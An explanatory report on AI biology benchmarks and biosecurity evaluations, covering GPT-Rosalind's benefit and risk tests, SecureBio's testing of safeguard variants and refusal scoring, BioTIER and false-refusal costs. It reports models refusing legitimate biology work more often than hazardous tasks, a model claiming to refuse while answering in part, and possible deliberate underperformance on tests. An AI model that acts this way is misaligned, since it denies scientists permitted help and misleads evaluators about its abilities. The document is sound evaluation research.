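If a better model raises $S$ from 20% to 60%, $P$ triples whatever the value of $H$. When $H$ is 50%, $P$ rises from 10% to 30%, but when $H$ is 0.1%, $P$ rises only from 0.02% to 0.06%. Better shared skills may therefore make little difference while other obstacles remain, then matter a great deal once someone removes them, even if the benchmark score hasn't changed. So the objection doesn't show that better shared skills are harmless.

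### Do the benchmarks measure those steps?

Some benchmarks come close to testing the steps that legitimate work and misuse share. TroubleshootingBench starts from protocols that scientists have used themselves. OpenAI's Yunyun Wang told Buntz that Labwork Bench starts from changes scientists made to their own protocols. Both measure a skill that someone would need to repair a harmful experiment.

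Other benchmarks mix such steps with work that an attacker would rarely need. The cholesterol problem in GeneBench requires correcting for statin use and for who came to a clinic. On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind scored far higher than GPT-5.5 in the translation category, which covers what laboratory results imply for patients. A better understanding of clinical trials helps drug companies but is of little use in an attack.

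The same benchmark also tests more transferable skills. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-Rosalind scored 0.079 higher than GPT-5.5 on criteria about designing experiments and 0.078 higher on criteria about critique or validation, gains nearly as large as the one for explaining mechanisms. A rise in the total score could come from any of these parts, so the total is a poor measure of the skills an attacker would also use. Separate scores for each type of task would be much more useful.

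### Does the skill transfer?

The best reason to expect skill to carry over is that the chemistry is the same whatever the experiment's purpose. An enzyme that stops working above a certain temperature does so in every laboratory, and a model that has learned to check for this in one protocol can check for it in another.

But much biological skill is specific to a field. A scientist who has worked with yeast for 20 years may have no idea why a colleague's virus samples keep failing. Similarly, extra training in drug discovery might teach a model many facts about drugs but almost nothing that helps with viruses. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much skill transfers.

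GPT-Rosalind-5.5 provides a rare test of whether skill at legitimate biology carries over to misuse, because it is GPT-5.5 with extra biology training. OpenAI says in the June system card that it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. If the skill does carry over, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should also beat GPT-5.5 on tests of risk.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5

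OpenAI gave both models ten tests, and it classifies four as tests of benefit and six as tests of risk. It also ran the risk tests on GPT-5.5 Pro, which can use roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-5.5 when it answers.

| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change in points | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labwork Bench | Benefit | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 | – |
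| LifeSciBench | Benefit | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 | – |
| Medicinal chemistry | Benefit | 25.1% | 27.5% | +2.4 | – |
| GeneBench | Benefit | 20.4% | 21.6% | +1.2 | – |
| TroubleshootingBench | Risk | 44.1% | 53.3% | +9.2 | 49.6% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Risk | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 | 81.7% |
| Protein binding | Risk | 0.4% | 3.1% | +2.7 | 0.0% |
| DNA design | Risk | 13.8% | 13.6% | −0.2 | 16.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Risk | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 | 36.7% |
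| Virology troubleshooting | Risk | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 | 55.3% |

The biorisk knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about all five of OpenAI's stages for creating a biological threat. Its score is based on the consensus of 32 answers to each question. The virology test uses both text and images, and more than one option may be correct. In the DNA design test, the model has to write sequences that bind strongly to gene-controlling proteins, and its score is how often it beats a free standard program.

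OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology. In the card's figures, it also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design, but the differences are about one question out of 108 and one prompt out of 550, respectively, so both are best read as ties.

The largest gain across the ten tests was on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI classifies as a test of risk. The second largest was on Labwork Bench, which it classifies as a test of benefit. Both test understanding of how a change in a procedure affects the result. The gains therefore seem to depend on the skill a test measures rather than OpenAI's label. This supports a limited version of the third premise: training on legitimate biology improved general troubleshooting, including on a risk test, but produced no visible gain in the specialised field the training left out.

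Even this limited reading is uncertain. Treating the two scores as independent results on 156 questions gives the 9.2-point gap on TroubleshootingBench a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the gap could be chance. This probably overstates the error, because both models answered the same questions. OpenAI also seems to have averaged several attempts, since no whole number of correct answers out of 156 gives the card's exact score of 53.31%. The card doesn't give the number of questions in the virology test, so the same calculation isn't possible for the 2.5-point drop.

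Virology is also one of the four fields in TroubleshootingBench. If a quarter of the questions were about virology and the model gained nothing on them, it would have to gain about 12 points on the rest to produce the overall rise. If it gained equally in all four fields, the training carried over to virology, and the lower score on the other test needs another explanation. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the scores for each field.

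One possible explanation is that the virology test uses images, while TroubleshootingBench has only written descriptions. GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 on LifeSciBench was also much smaller on tasks with files or links than on text-only tasks. If the extra training did little to improve how the model reads images, it could fall behind on the virology test without knowing less virology.

Refusals could also affect the comparison, because GPT-5.5 is more likely than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse biology questions, and OpenAI doesn't say in the card how it counted refusals. They probably don't explain the whole pattern, though. GPT-5.5 would be most likely to refuse questions about viruses, so GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should have gained most on the virology test, but it did worse there.

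Risk scores may also rise without extra biology training. GPT-5.5 Pro had none, but its larger computing budget raised the score by 5.5 points on TroubleshootingBench, 3.4 on biorisk knowledge and 1.6 on virology. Better general reasoning can therefore raise scores on both legitimate and risk-related tests, even if practice at legitimate biology contributes nothing to skill at misuse. The reason for the increase may not matter much to someone watching for danger, but it matters to a developer deciding whether a biology dataset is safe to train on.

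Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came from a single training run, and although it was "not specifically trained on virology", it may have retained whatever GPT-5.5 had already learned about viruses. A better experiment would start with several copies of the same model. Researchers would train some on one area of harmless biology, some on another and some on an equal amount of material from outside biology. They would repeat each run to measure chance variation, then give all the copies the same risk tests. If only the biology-trained copies improved, that would be good evidence of carry-over.

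A later pair of models shows that virology scores can rise while scores on other biology tests fall. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. The scores exclude refused questions, so the declines don't come from counting refusals as wrong answers.

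### How much of a warning is a higher score?

Even if all three premises are partly true, a rising score may be a weak warning. Almost every new model scores higher on research benchmarks, whether or not it has become more useful to an attacker, so a higher score does little to show which models have.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $D$ mean that a new model could give an attacker more help than the old one, and $R$ that its benchmark score is higher. Then

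$$\frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(\text{not } D \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score rises for 95% of models that have become more dangerous and for 80% of those that haven't. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that the new model is more dangerous should raise it only to about 54% if the score rises, but should lower it to 20%, a much larger change, if the score doesn't rise.

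That reassurance assumes that dangerous ability rarely grows without a higher benchmark score, and the results for GPT-6.2 Astra give reason to doubt that assumption. A higher score is a more useful warning when the test is closer to the skills an attacker would need. If scores rose for only 40% of the models that hadn't become more dangerous, a rise would justify increasing the estimated probability that a model had become more dangerous from 50% to about 70%. A gain on unpublished troubleshooting questions is therefore probably better evidence of increased danger than the same gain on all of LifeSciBench, although nobody has measured these rates for real benchmarks.

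### Can beneficial capability and risk be measured separately?

OpenAI reports the two kinds of test in separate parts of its system cards. Beneficial capability evaluations measure how well a model does the research-support tasks that OpenAI designed it for. Preparedness evaluations measure what OpenAI calls "related but distinct risk-relevant capabilities". OpenAI compares the preparedness results with thresholds for severe harm and uses those results to decide on safeguards and release. The October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same two headings.

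There are good reasons to keep general benchmarks and risk tests separate. An average over many tasks is useful to a drug company that wants to know how a model performs across its ordinary work. Someone judging risk cares about the few abilities that could remove an obstacle for an attacker, and a broad average could hide a large change in one of them. Risk tests also need to cover subjects, such as virology, that a general benchmark may barely include.

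Separate lists also help keep the risk tests out of training. OpenAI built LifeSciBench partly to "continuously improve" the real-world impact of GPT-Rosalind, so it has a reason to work on the tasks where the model does badly. If it did the same with its risk tests, it would train the model in the abilities it wants to monitor. The tests would also become a worse measure of what the model can do on questions it hasn't practised.

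But OpenAI's lists don't separate the skills themselves. Its product page, *GPT-Rosalind*, advertises help with troubleshooting protocols. The ability to give a customer better advice about a failed experiment counts as a benefit on Labwork Bench and a risk on TroubleshootingBench.

Protein design is an even harder case. In one risk test in the June card, the model must pick which of five proteins binds to a target. OpenAI reasons that offensive uses would probably require expert knowledge of how a protein's sequence determines its function, and proposes 50% as the level for concern. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented the design of binding proteins as a scientific advance, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets.

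These results don't show that the GPT-6 models have passed the 50% level. Designing a protein is a different task from choosing among five very similar candidates, all of which a standard program already predicts will bind. The June test may also have been unintentionally hard. Picking one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time, but the three models scored between 0% and 3.1%. The models weren't told that only one candidate binds, so they may often have chosen the wrong number of candidates. Still, both tasks depend on knowing which sequences make working proteins, and OpenAI has treated that knowledge as a danger in one document and an achievement in another.

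Some of the risk tests that OpenAI lists under preparedness in the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum measure skills that researchers could also use to develop treatments. One tests predictions about the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Another is about the function of SHP2, a protein that drug developers target in cancer.

Even virology, the clearest example of a risk subject, has major benefits. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers GPT-Rosalind to trusted developers and public-health partners for work such as detecting outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures. These users would want a model that is better at virology troubleshooting, so the 2.5-point drop on that test is a small loss for them, though mildly good news for someone worried about attackers.

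*ABC-Bench* puts benign and dual-use tasks in a single biosecurity benchmark, whereas OpenAI separates them. All the agents tested beat the median expert on every task. They did better on tasks that drew on published knowledge and documented protocols than on those that needed new reasoning about biological data. This difference was easy to see with the tasks together, but might have been missed if they had been in two separate lists.

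Separating beneficial tests from safety tests is useful for making decisions but misleading as a description of what the tests measure. OpenAI can reasonably set a safety threshold for TroubleshootingBench and none for Labwork Bench, but it would be a mistake to ignore a sudden jump in Labwork Bench scores because the test is listed as beneficial. To avoid this, a system card could keep the two categories and also group the results by skill, so readers could see all the troubleshooting scores together.

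### What to publish

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders rerun the tests, find faulty questions and check whether scores reflect the intended ability. But published tasks can end up in training data, and some contain information that could help an attacker. Benchmark developers in biology have handled this trade-off in very different ways.

| Test | What its makers released | What they withheld | Reason |
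|---|---|---|---|
| LABBench2 | The benchmark, for anyone to download | – | – |
| GeneBench-Pro | Ten of 129 problems | The rest, apart from 50 given to an independent tester | To prevent contamination |
| LifeSciBench | Six example tasks and overall results | Nearly all the other tasks and rubrics | Possible limits from licensing, privacy, proprietary information and biological safety |
| Labwork Bench | A short description and scores | The data | Proprietary, which also prevents contamination |
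| Biorisk knowledge | A description and scores | All the questions | Unpublished, which prevents contamination |
| Threat ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra | The experts' overall verdict | Specific findings | They could draw attention to harmful ideas |

Readers can use the six published LifeSciBench tasks to examine the marking and find weaknesses in particular rubrics, but six tasks are far too few to check the ranking. A pass rate near 36% measured on six randomly chosen tasks would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. With 100 random tasks, the standard error would be about 5 points, small enough to detect a large error in OpenAI's figure. OpenAI could therefore allow a useful check by giving an outside tester a modest random sample, without publishing more tasks.

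OpenAI's planned independent leaderboards come close to this. They will include portions of GeneBench and OpenAI's medicinal chemistry benchmark as well as LifeSciBench. Buntz also asked about Labwork Bench, but OpenAI didn't include it in the plan. The leaderboards could check OpenAI's scores only if the portions were chosen at random. Artificial Analysis received mostly harder GeneBench-Pro problems rather than a random sample.

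OpenAI has an extra reason to keep LifeSciBench tasks private, because models can browse the web without restriction while they answer. If OpenAI published every rubric, a model could find the rubric during the test and write an answer to match, even if it hadn't seen the rubric in training. Blocking certain websites would help only until someone copied the tasks elsewhere.

Contamination and hazard need different treatment. Contamination makes a benchmark's scores misleading, but its developers can write new questions and publish the retired ones. Hazardous information, however, may stay dangerous for decades. If a hazardous question and its answer get into training data, they make the test unreliable and may also teach the model the knowledge that the test was meant to detect.

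Liu and colleagues write that they "excluded or restricted content" that could create biological safety risks if it spread widely. Restricting a task limits who can see it, but the task still counts towards the score. Excluding a task makes the benchmark safer to share but also removes some of the work most relevant to misuse. The paper doesn't report how many tasks OpenAI excluded, so it is unclear how much the exclusions weaken LifeSciBench as evidence about risk.

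Withholding information also requires readers to trust whoever holds it. For the test of threat ideas, OpenAI published the experts' verdict and no specific findings. This seems right, since a list of successful prompts could guide attackers. But nobody outside the group can judge whether the experts tried hard enough, and the verdict favours the company that released it.

Independent testers offer a partial solution. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published its methods, results and limitations. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided how to run the tests. Readers still can't repeat the work, but they have an assessment from an organisation that didn't build the model, and it includes unfavourable findings about the model's safeguards.

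### When a benchmark steers development

A benchmark can also change the abilities it measures, because developers can see where their models fail and collect training data for those tasks. OpenAI says it uses LifeSciBench to direct progress towards the needs of life-sciences research. The planned leaderboards would give other leading AI companies the same guidance.

If skill at legitimate biology carries over to misuse, a benchmark that speeds up progress in legitimate biology could speed up dangerous abilities too. A detailed test of troubleshooting would be a particular concern, because the results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 suggest that troubleshooting skill carries over between tests of benefit and tests of risk. Sharing the test with every company could spread the effect beyond the company that wrote it.

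Companies would try to make their models better at biology even without a public benchmark, because drug developers will pay for the improvement. No study has compared progress with and without a benchmark such as LifeSciBench, so it is unknown how much one speeds up progress, if at all. A good benchmark could even make development safer by drawing effort towards work with few harmful uses. OpenAI improved GPT-Rosalind-5.5's scores in medicinal chemistry and genomics without raising its virology score, which gives this idea some support.

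Which tasks a benchmark includes therefore matters more than whether it steers development. Tasks about clinical trials or drug side effects give companies a valuable goal that an attacker would rarely share. Tasks about fixing laboratory procedures are also valuable, but the case for keeping them private and using them only for measurement is stronger.

Using a benchmark to guide training also makes it less useful as a warning. A company that trains its model for LifeSciBench may teach it which details rubric writers tend to reward, which would raise the score even if the model were no better at research. The score then becomes a weaker indicator of any wider ability, harmful or beneficial. To find out whether that ability has grown, the company needs tests it has never used to guide training.

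## Evaluations built for biosecurity: capability and refusal

AI companies can get tests their models have never trained on from outside groups. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, writes such tests and runs them on companies' models before release. Its main project in 2025 was the Virology Capabilities Test. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, the group also wrote three related tests, which it has not made public, covering molecular biology, human pathogens and knowledge that only a few specialists have.

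In biosecurity tests, a model's refusal may be the right response, but it may also hide an ability the evaluator is trying to measure.

### Ability, willingness and available help

Evaluators separately measure what a model can do, what it refuses to do, and what help a user actually gets, because these can differ. A model may be able to answer a dangerous question but refuse. If it doesn't refuse, a filter outside the model may still block the request, or the answer may be wrong.

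Developers safeguard a model by training it to decline some requests and by adding classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests and answers that look dangerous. For its December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested variants that had the same underlying model but different safeguards.

| Variant | Model declines some requests | Classifiers | What a test of it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
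| "Railfree" | No | Off | What the model can do |
| Classifiers off | Yes | Off | What the model is willing to do |
| Production | Yes | On | What help an ordinary user can get |

The railfree variant gives the best estimate of ability because nothing stops it from answering. The public never gets this variant, but its results matter because safeguards can fail and someone who stole the model could try to remove them. The middle variant shows how much protection would remain if the classifiers failed or OpenAI switched them off for vetted customers. Testing it revealed a weakness in the model's own refusals that the classifiers would have hidden, which OpenAI corrected before release.

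Models' refusal rates can be compared fairly only if the same safeguards are switched on. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model refused fewer hazardous questions than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.4 had been tested with its classifiers on, and OpenAI had switched them off for the GPT-5.5 test. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such questions after release.

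### What a refusal-corrected score leaves out

Evaluators often report a refusal-corrected score, which excludes the questions that a model refused. Let $r$ be the share of questions it refuses, and $c$ the share of the remaining questions that it gets right. The refusal-corrected score is $c$. If refusals count as wrong answers, the score is $(1-r)c$. The model's full ability is

$$A = (1-r)\,c + r\,q,$$

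where $q$ is the share of the refused questions that it would have got right. The test can't reveal $q$.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model refuses 40 of them and gets 42 of the other 60 right. Its refusal-corrected score is 70%, but a user who asked all 100 questions would get only 42 right answers. The model's full ability could be anywhere from 42%, if it couldn't have answered any of the refused questions correctly, to 82%, if it could have answered all of them.

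A model is most likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, so a score corrected for refusals describes its ability on the safer part of the test. Someone judging risk would care more about its ability on the questions that look dangerous.

Refusals make some published results hard to interpret. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score but refused more than 90% of the questions, so its score if it had answered them all could be anywhere from below 10% to above 95%. The way refusals are scored can also reverse a ranking. On the test of specialist knowledge, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.5 by 57.2% to 53.2% after correction. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and GPT-5.5 about 5%, so if refusals were counted as wrong, GPT-5.4 would fall to about 48%, behind GPT-5.5 at about 51%.

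A model can refuse a request and still give the user some help. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then gave part of the answer anyway. On several tasks in a protein-design test called ABLE, the model's average score was higher than the share of runs it didn't refuse, which is possible only if some refused runs earned points. The corrected score excludes those runs, so it doesn't count help that a user would have received.

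The correction also removes only visible refusals. A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer would look as if it didn't know the right one. Mowshowitz has this worry about the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing a railfree variant wouldn't necessarily resolve it, because a model that recognises a test might underperform for reasons unrelated to its refusal training.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

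The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory virology, some with images. Like OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, it has many questions about why an experiment failed, but it concentrates on methods with dual-use potential. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A question may have several correct answers, and the model has to select all of them.

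The first GPT-6.2 Astra variant with classifiers off scored about 61% after correction for refusals, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The four variants that SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62%, so the differences in safeguards had little effect on accuracy for the questions each variant answered.

All-or-nothing marking makes the gap between the model and the experts look larger than it would if each statement were marked separately. Suppose each question has five statements to judge, and the judgements are independent. An expert who judges 74% of statements correctly would get all five right about 22% of the time, while a model that judges 91% correctly would do so about 62% of the time. The experts in this example make about three times as many mistakes as the model, which is still a large difference, but they judge most statements correctly. Experts also often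 answer only some of a test's questions, so they and the model may not have answered the same set.

A high score on a test with answer options can come partly from clues in the options. SecureBio wrote a second version that is harder to answer using such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too. This is good evidence that the shortcuts SecureBio removed don't explain the result. The score doesn't show that the model could guide someone through the same work in a laboratory, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers.

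The score has risen from 52% for the pre-release GPT-5.5 in April. Some of the increase may come from the harness, since SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without OpenAI's Codex software.

ReproBAIT tests whether an agent can build a working version of a biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. SecureBio then compares the new version's performance with the published figure. If the original tool scored 0.80 on some measure and the agent's version scored 0.72, the agent would recover 90% of the published performance. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra recovered between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so at least one of its versions outperformed the original.

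If SecureBio calculates these percentages as a simple ratio of the new tool's performance to the published tool's, a poor tool can still score fairly high. For example, guessing would correctly sort proteins into two equally common groups half the time. If the published tool was right 80% of the time, guessing would recover about 63% of its performance. A result near 78% may therefore represent a much weaker tool than it suggests, while a result above 100% is impressive by any measure. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% on average, but SecureBio's summary for GPT-6.2 Astra gives only a range, so it isn't clear how much the newer model improved.

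The test matters for biosecurity because developers may withhold a biological AI tool's software to prevent misuse, and withholding it gives less protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper.

Overall, SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological ability since GPT-6 Astra. That is reassuring, but the level of ability is much less so, because both models scored far above the experts.

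The assessment was also quick. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Changes to the harness can raise a model's score substantially, as Anthropic found with CORE-Bench, and users have months to find such improvements. Results from a short test are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

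### ABC-Bench and its expert baseline

*ABC-Bench* tests whether agents can do practical biology with software, including work that could help someone cause harm. It has three tasks, each with up to ten variations. Two cover widely used laboratory methods, and the third is more clearly dual-use. The tasks correspond to some, but not all, of the steps on one possible path to harm, so that evaluators can consider the scores together. The agent gets the software it needs and submits a file, which a program checks against fixed criteria.

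The paper gives results for eight models, each tested ten times per task, and for human experts. The experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, as well as at least one year of practical molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They earned $200 per task, couldn't use AI and had up to five hours.

Experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks. The best models got perfect scores in all ten runs on the two tasks that use well-documented methods, and did worse on the third, which has no published procedure.

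Some of the experts' errors were in programming, which a laboratory scientist could pass to a colleague. Many experts probably also ran out of time, since they spent 175 hours in total, or about five hours per attempt. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they were bad biologists. Only 9 to 13 people's results counted for each task. The comparison shows that the agents outperform experts working alone with limited time, but a small team with a week to work would be much harder to beat.

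Refusals also leave gaps in the results. Three of the eight models, all recent, refused every attempt at the most sensitive task, so the paper's statement that every model beat the median expert on every task can't apply to them on that task. The paper marks scores with high refusal rates as low-confidence, which is more useful than giving a refusal-corrected figure with no warning.

A single attempt may also understate how much a model can help a user. In the benchmark's trial of one model's programs on a real laboratory robot, a person passed any software errors back to the model until the program ran. The model succeeded more often than it had in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work. Real users can also pass errors back, and a biosecurity test without this feedback will miss the extra help they can get.

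### A search for new threat ideas

ABC-Bench and the virology test both give the model problems that are already defined. In the experiment where two experts in pandemic science looked for new threat ideas, the model had to define the problem itself. Turner quotes the experts as saying that it showed "weakness" at this. Refusals weren't the obstacle, because the experts used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without guardrails.

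This agrees with the pattern on ABC-Bench, where models did best with documented methods. It contrasts with SecureBio's interviews with GPT-5.5. In one, an expert described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a then-unpublished study. The two findings are compatible because planning how to answer a question is a different skill from thinking of the question.

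The verdict is hard to interpret because the published account doesn't say how an earlier model or a group of human biologists did with the same prompts. "Weakness" may mean that the model was worse than a student or only that it was worse than the two experts. The experts imitated a novice in their prompts but judged the answers with their own knowledge. A real novice would have trouble telling a good idea from a bad one, so the model would be even less useful to them. OpenAI called the test a pilot, and its results are best treated as preliminary.

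### BioTIER's two scores

Refusal tests measure what a model is willing to do. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present 542 questions that 15 specialists wrote by hand and sorted into three sets:

- 249 questions on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for general users.
- 149 questions on dual-use research, which a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers.
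- 144 questions on harmless biology, including some that come close to a dangerous subject, which a model should always answer.

The first two sets give a "refuse" score, the share of hazardous questions that the model refuses. The third gives a "permit" score, the share of harmless questions that it answers. Each model gets every question ten times, without tools. If a filter hasn't already blocked the request, three small AI models vote on whether the answer contains the requested information. An answer with a warning still counts as an answer, while a vague reply that avoids the substance counts as a refusal.

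Across 52 models, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Permit scores varied much less, and most were above 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refuse score and the lowest permit score (76.3%).

BioTIER doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a weak model that answers every dangerous question with nonsense would get the same refuse score as an expert model that answers them all accurately. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as a limit on how much information a user could get, not a measure of real help. SecureBio, which developed BioTIER, plans to test how well refusals withstand users who try to get around them, but the current score doesn't measure this.

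### Why one refusal rate misleads

A program that refuses everything would get a perfect refuse score and be useless. One way to combine the two scores is Youden's $J$, which statisticians use for medical tests:

$$J = \text{share of hazardous questions refused} - \text{share of harmless questions refused}.$$

It is 100 points for perfect judgement and zero for a system that refuses both kinds equally often. The table shows it for BioTIER results, and the later results come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

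| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% | About 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% | About 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 73 |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | About 98% | About 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% | 65 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on refusals of hazardous questions but last on $J$. $J$ weights a missed hazard and a blocked harmless question equally, which few people who work on biosecurity would accept. If a missed hazard counted five times as much, both Claude models would rank above the other two. The ranking depends on a value judgement about how to weight the two errors, and publishing both scores lets readers apply their own weights.

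Even on its own, a refuse score combines refusals of the most dangerous questions with refusals of dual-use ones. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous questions and answered all 149 dual-use ones would score 63%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 66%. A model that refused about two-thirds of each set would score about the same. The first model would offer much better protection against catastrophe and be more useful to a working virologist. Separate scores for the two sets would distinguish the models.

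An average can also hide a gap in one subject. Marshall and colleagues found that one topic, which they don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous questions that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic. A developer could fix such a gap without making the model stricter about anything else.

Scores also go out of date. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's had fallen from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's score hardly changed. Most of Gemini's new refusals came from a filter that hadn't been blocking requests before, so Google had probably changed the safeguards around the model rather than the model itself. A refusal score in a system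 card may therefore not reflect how the current product behaves.

Gemini refused far more hazardous questions after the change, but its permit score changed by no more than about two points. Claude Opus 5.5's permit score rose by 19 points in a week, while its refuse score barely moved. Both developers improved one score with almost no effect on the other, so at least some false refusals come from poor filters rather than an unavoidable trade-off between safety and usefulness.

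### Hazards concealed in the data

Each BioTIER question requires a single reply, while an agent doing research may work through files for hours. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests refusals in this kind of work. It has 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, which an agent can find only by analysing the attached data. The study covered 16 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per task.

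Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate work more often than the hazardous work.

Filters run by the model's provider caused most of the refusals, usually before the agent had looked at the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. *RefusalBench*, a separate comparison of 19 models in May 2026, had similar results. It found that 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code, and concluded that the refusals mostly reflected how users accessed the models, not the models' weights. Results from testing a model through one service may therefore not apply to the same model through another.

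Wintermute and colleagues argue that the filters respond to alarming words instead of danger. Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because strict filters would refuse more of both kinds however they worked. Wintermute and colleagues also filled the routine tasks with words that might trigger a filter and wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs, which makes a higher refusal rate on the routine tasks likely. The results show that filters can fail in this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

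Refusing a hazardous task isn't necessarily a success. A filter that blocks the task because of a technical term in the request hasn't detected the hazard in the data, and would block a harmless task with the same wording. A single refusal rate counts this kind of refusal the same as one based on the hazard itself.

In a second version of the test, the agents judged whether each task was safe instead of doing it. Wintermute and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%, and take this as a preliminary sign that more reasoning could improve detection. But GPT-5.5 also refused more of the routine tasks, up from about 4% to 20%, not counting those its filter blocked. Asking the model to look for danger made it refuse more tasks of both kinds, and its false alarms increased more than its correct refusals. A larger test with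 the filters off would show whether agents can learn to distinguish hazardous tasks from routine ones.

### What false refusals cost

A refusal at any step can stop an agent's whole task. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of steps, independently of each other, a 30-step task will fail about 45% of the time. A filter that seems accurate on single questions can therefore make an agent unreliable on long tasks.

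Harmful requests are also rare compared with legitimate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and only 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, a ratio of roughly 1 to 105. This might still be worthwhile if a single harmful answer could contribute to a catastrophe, but the filter would block legitimate requests from many students, doctors and scientists.

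Some scientists find false refusals a considerable burden. Patrick Boyle, who co-wrote BioSecBench-Refusal, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that when he uses leading models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". He has an interest in looser filters, but bede.im reports similar trouble. Claude refused to explain basic genetics terms but discussed more sensitive subjects in the same week. Marshall and colleagues found that most false refusals involved questions close to a dangerous subject, so refusals of basic questions may be unusual. They are still a problem, because scientists can't plan work around a model if they can't predict which requests will fail.

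Refusals can also send users to models with weaker safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 refused Joshua Quick's question about patient samples. He graded the other models' answers, giving two open-weight models 85% and Claude Opus 5 75%. One of the open-weight answers cost five cents. This was one question with one judge, so it doesn't establish which model is better at biology, but it shows that a scientist who gets a refusal may have a good alternative.

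An attacker may have the same alternatives. In BioTIER, the most permissive model answered 95% of the hazardous questions, and no open-weight model refused even half of them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the best closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in ability. On that estimate, when a leading model refuses an attacker, or wrongly refuses a scientist, the user mainly loses the model's advantage over the best open-weight model.

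## From a model's score to real-world risk

Uplift is how much more someone can achieve with an AI system than with other available resources. The more help people can get elsewhere, the less any one model adds.

### The comparison group

An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group could use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with a new model's help. The table shows the model's uplift against three comparison groups.

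| Comparison group | Success rate | Uplift in points | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2% | 18 | 10 times |
| Internet search | 10% | 10 | 2 times |
| Internet search and an older model | 16% | 4 | 1.25 times |

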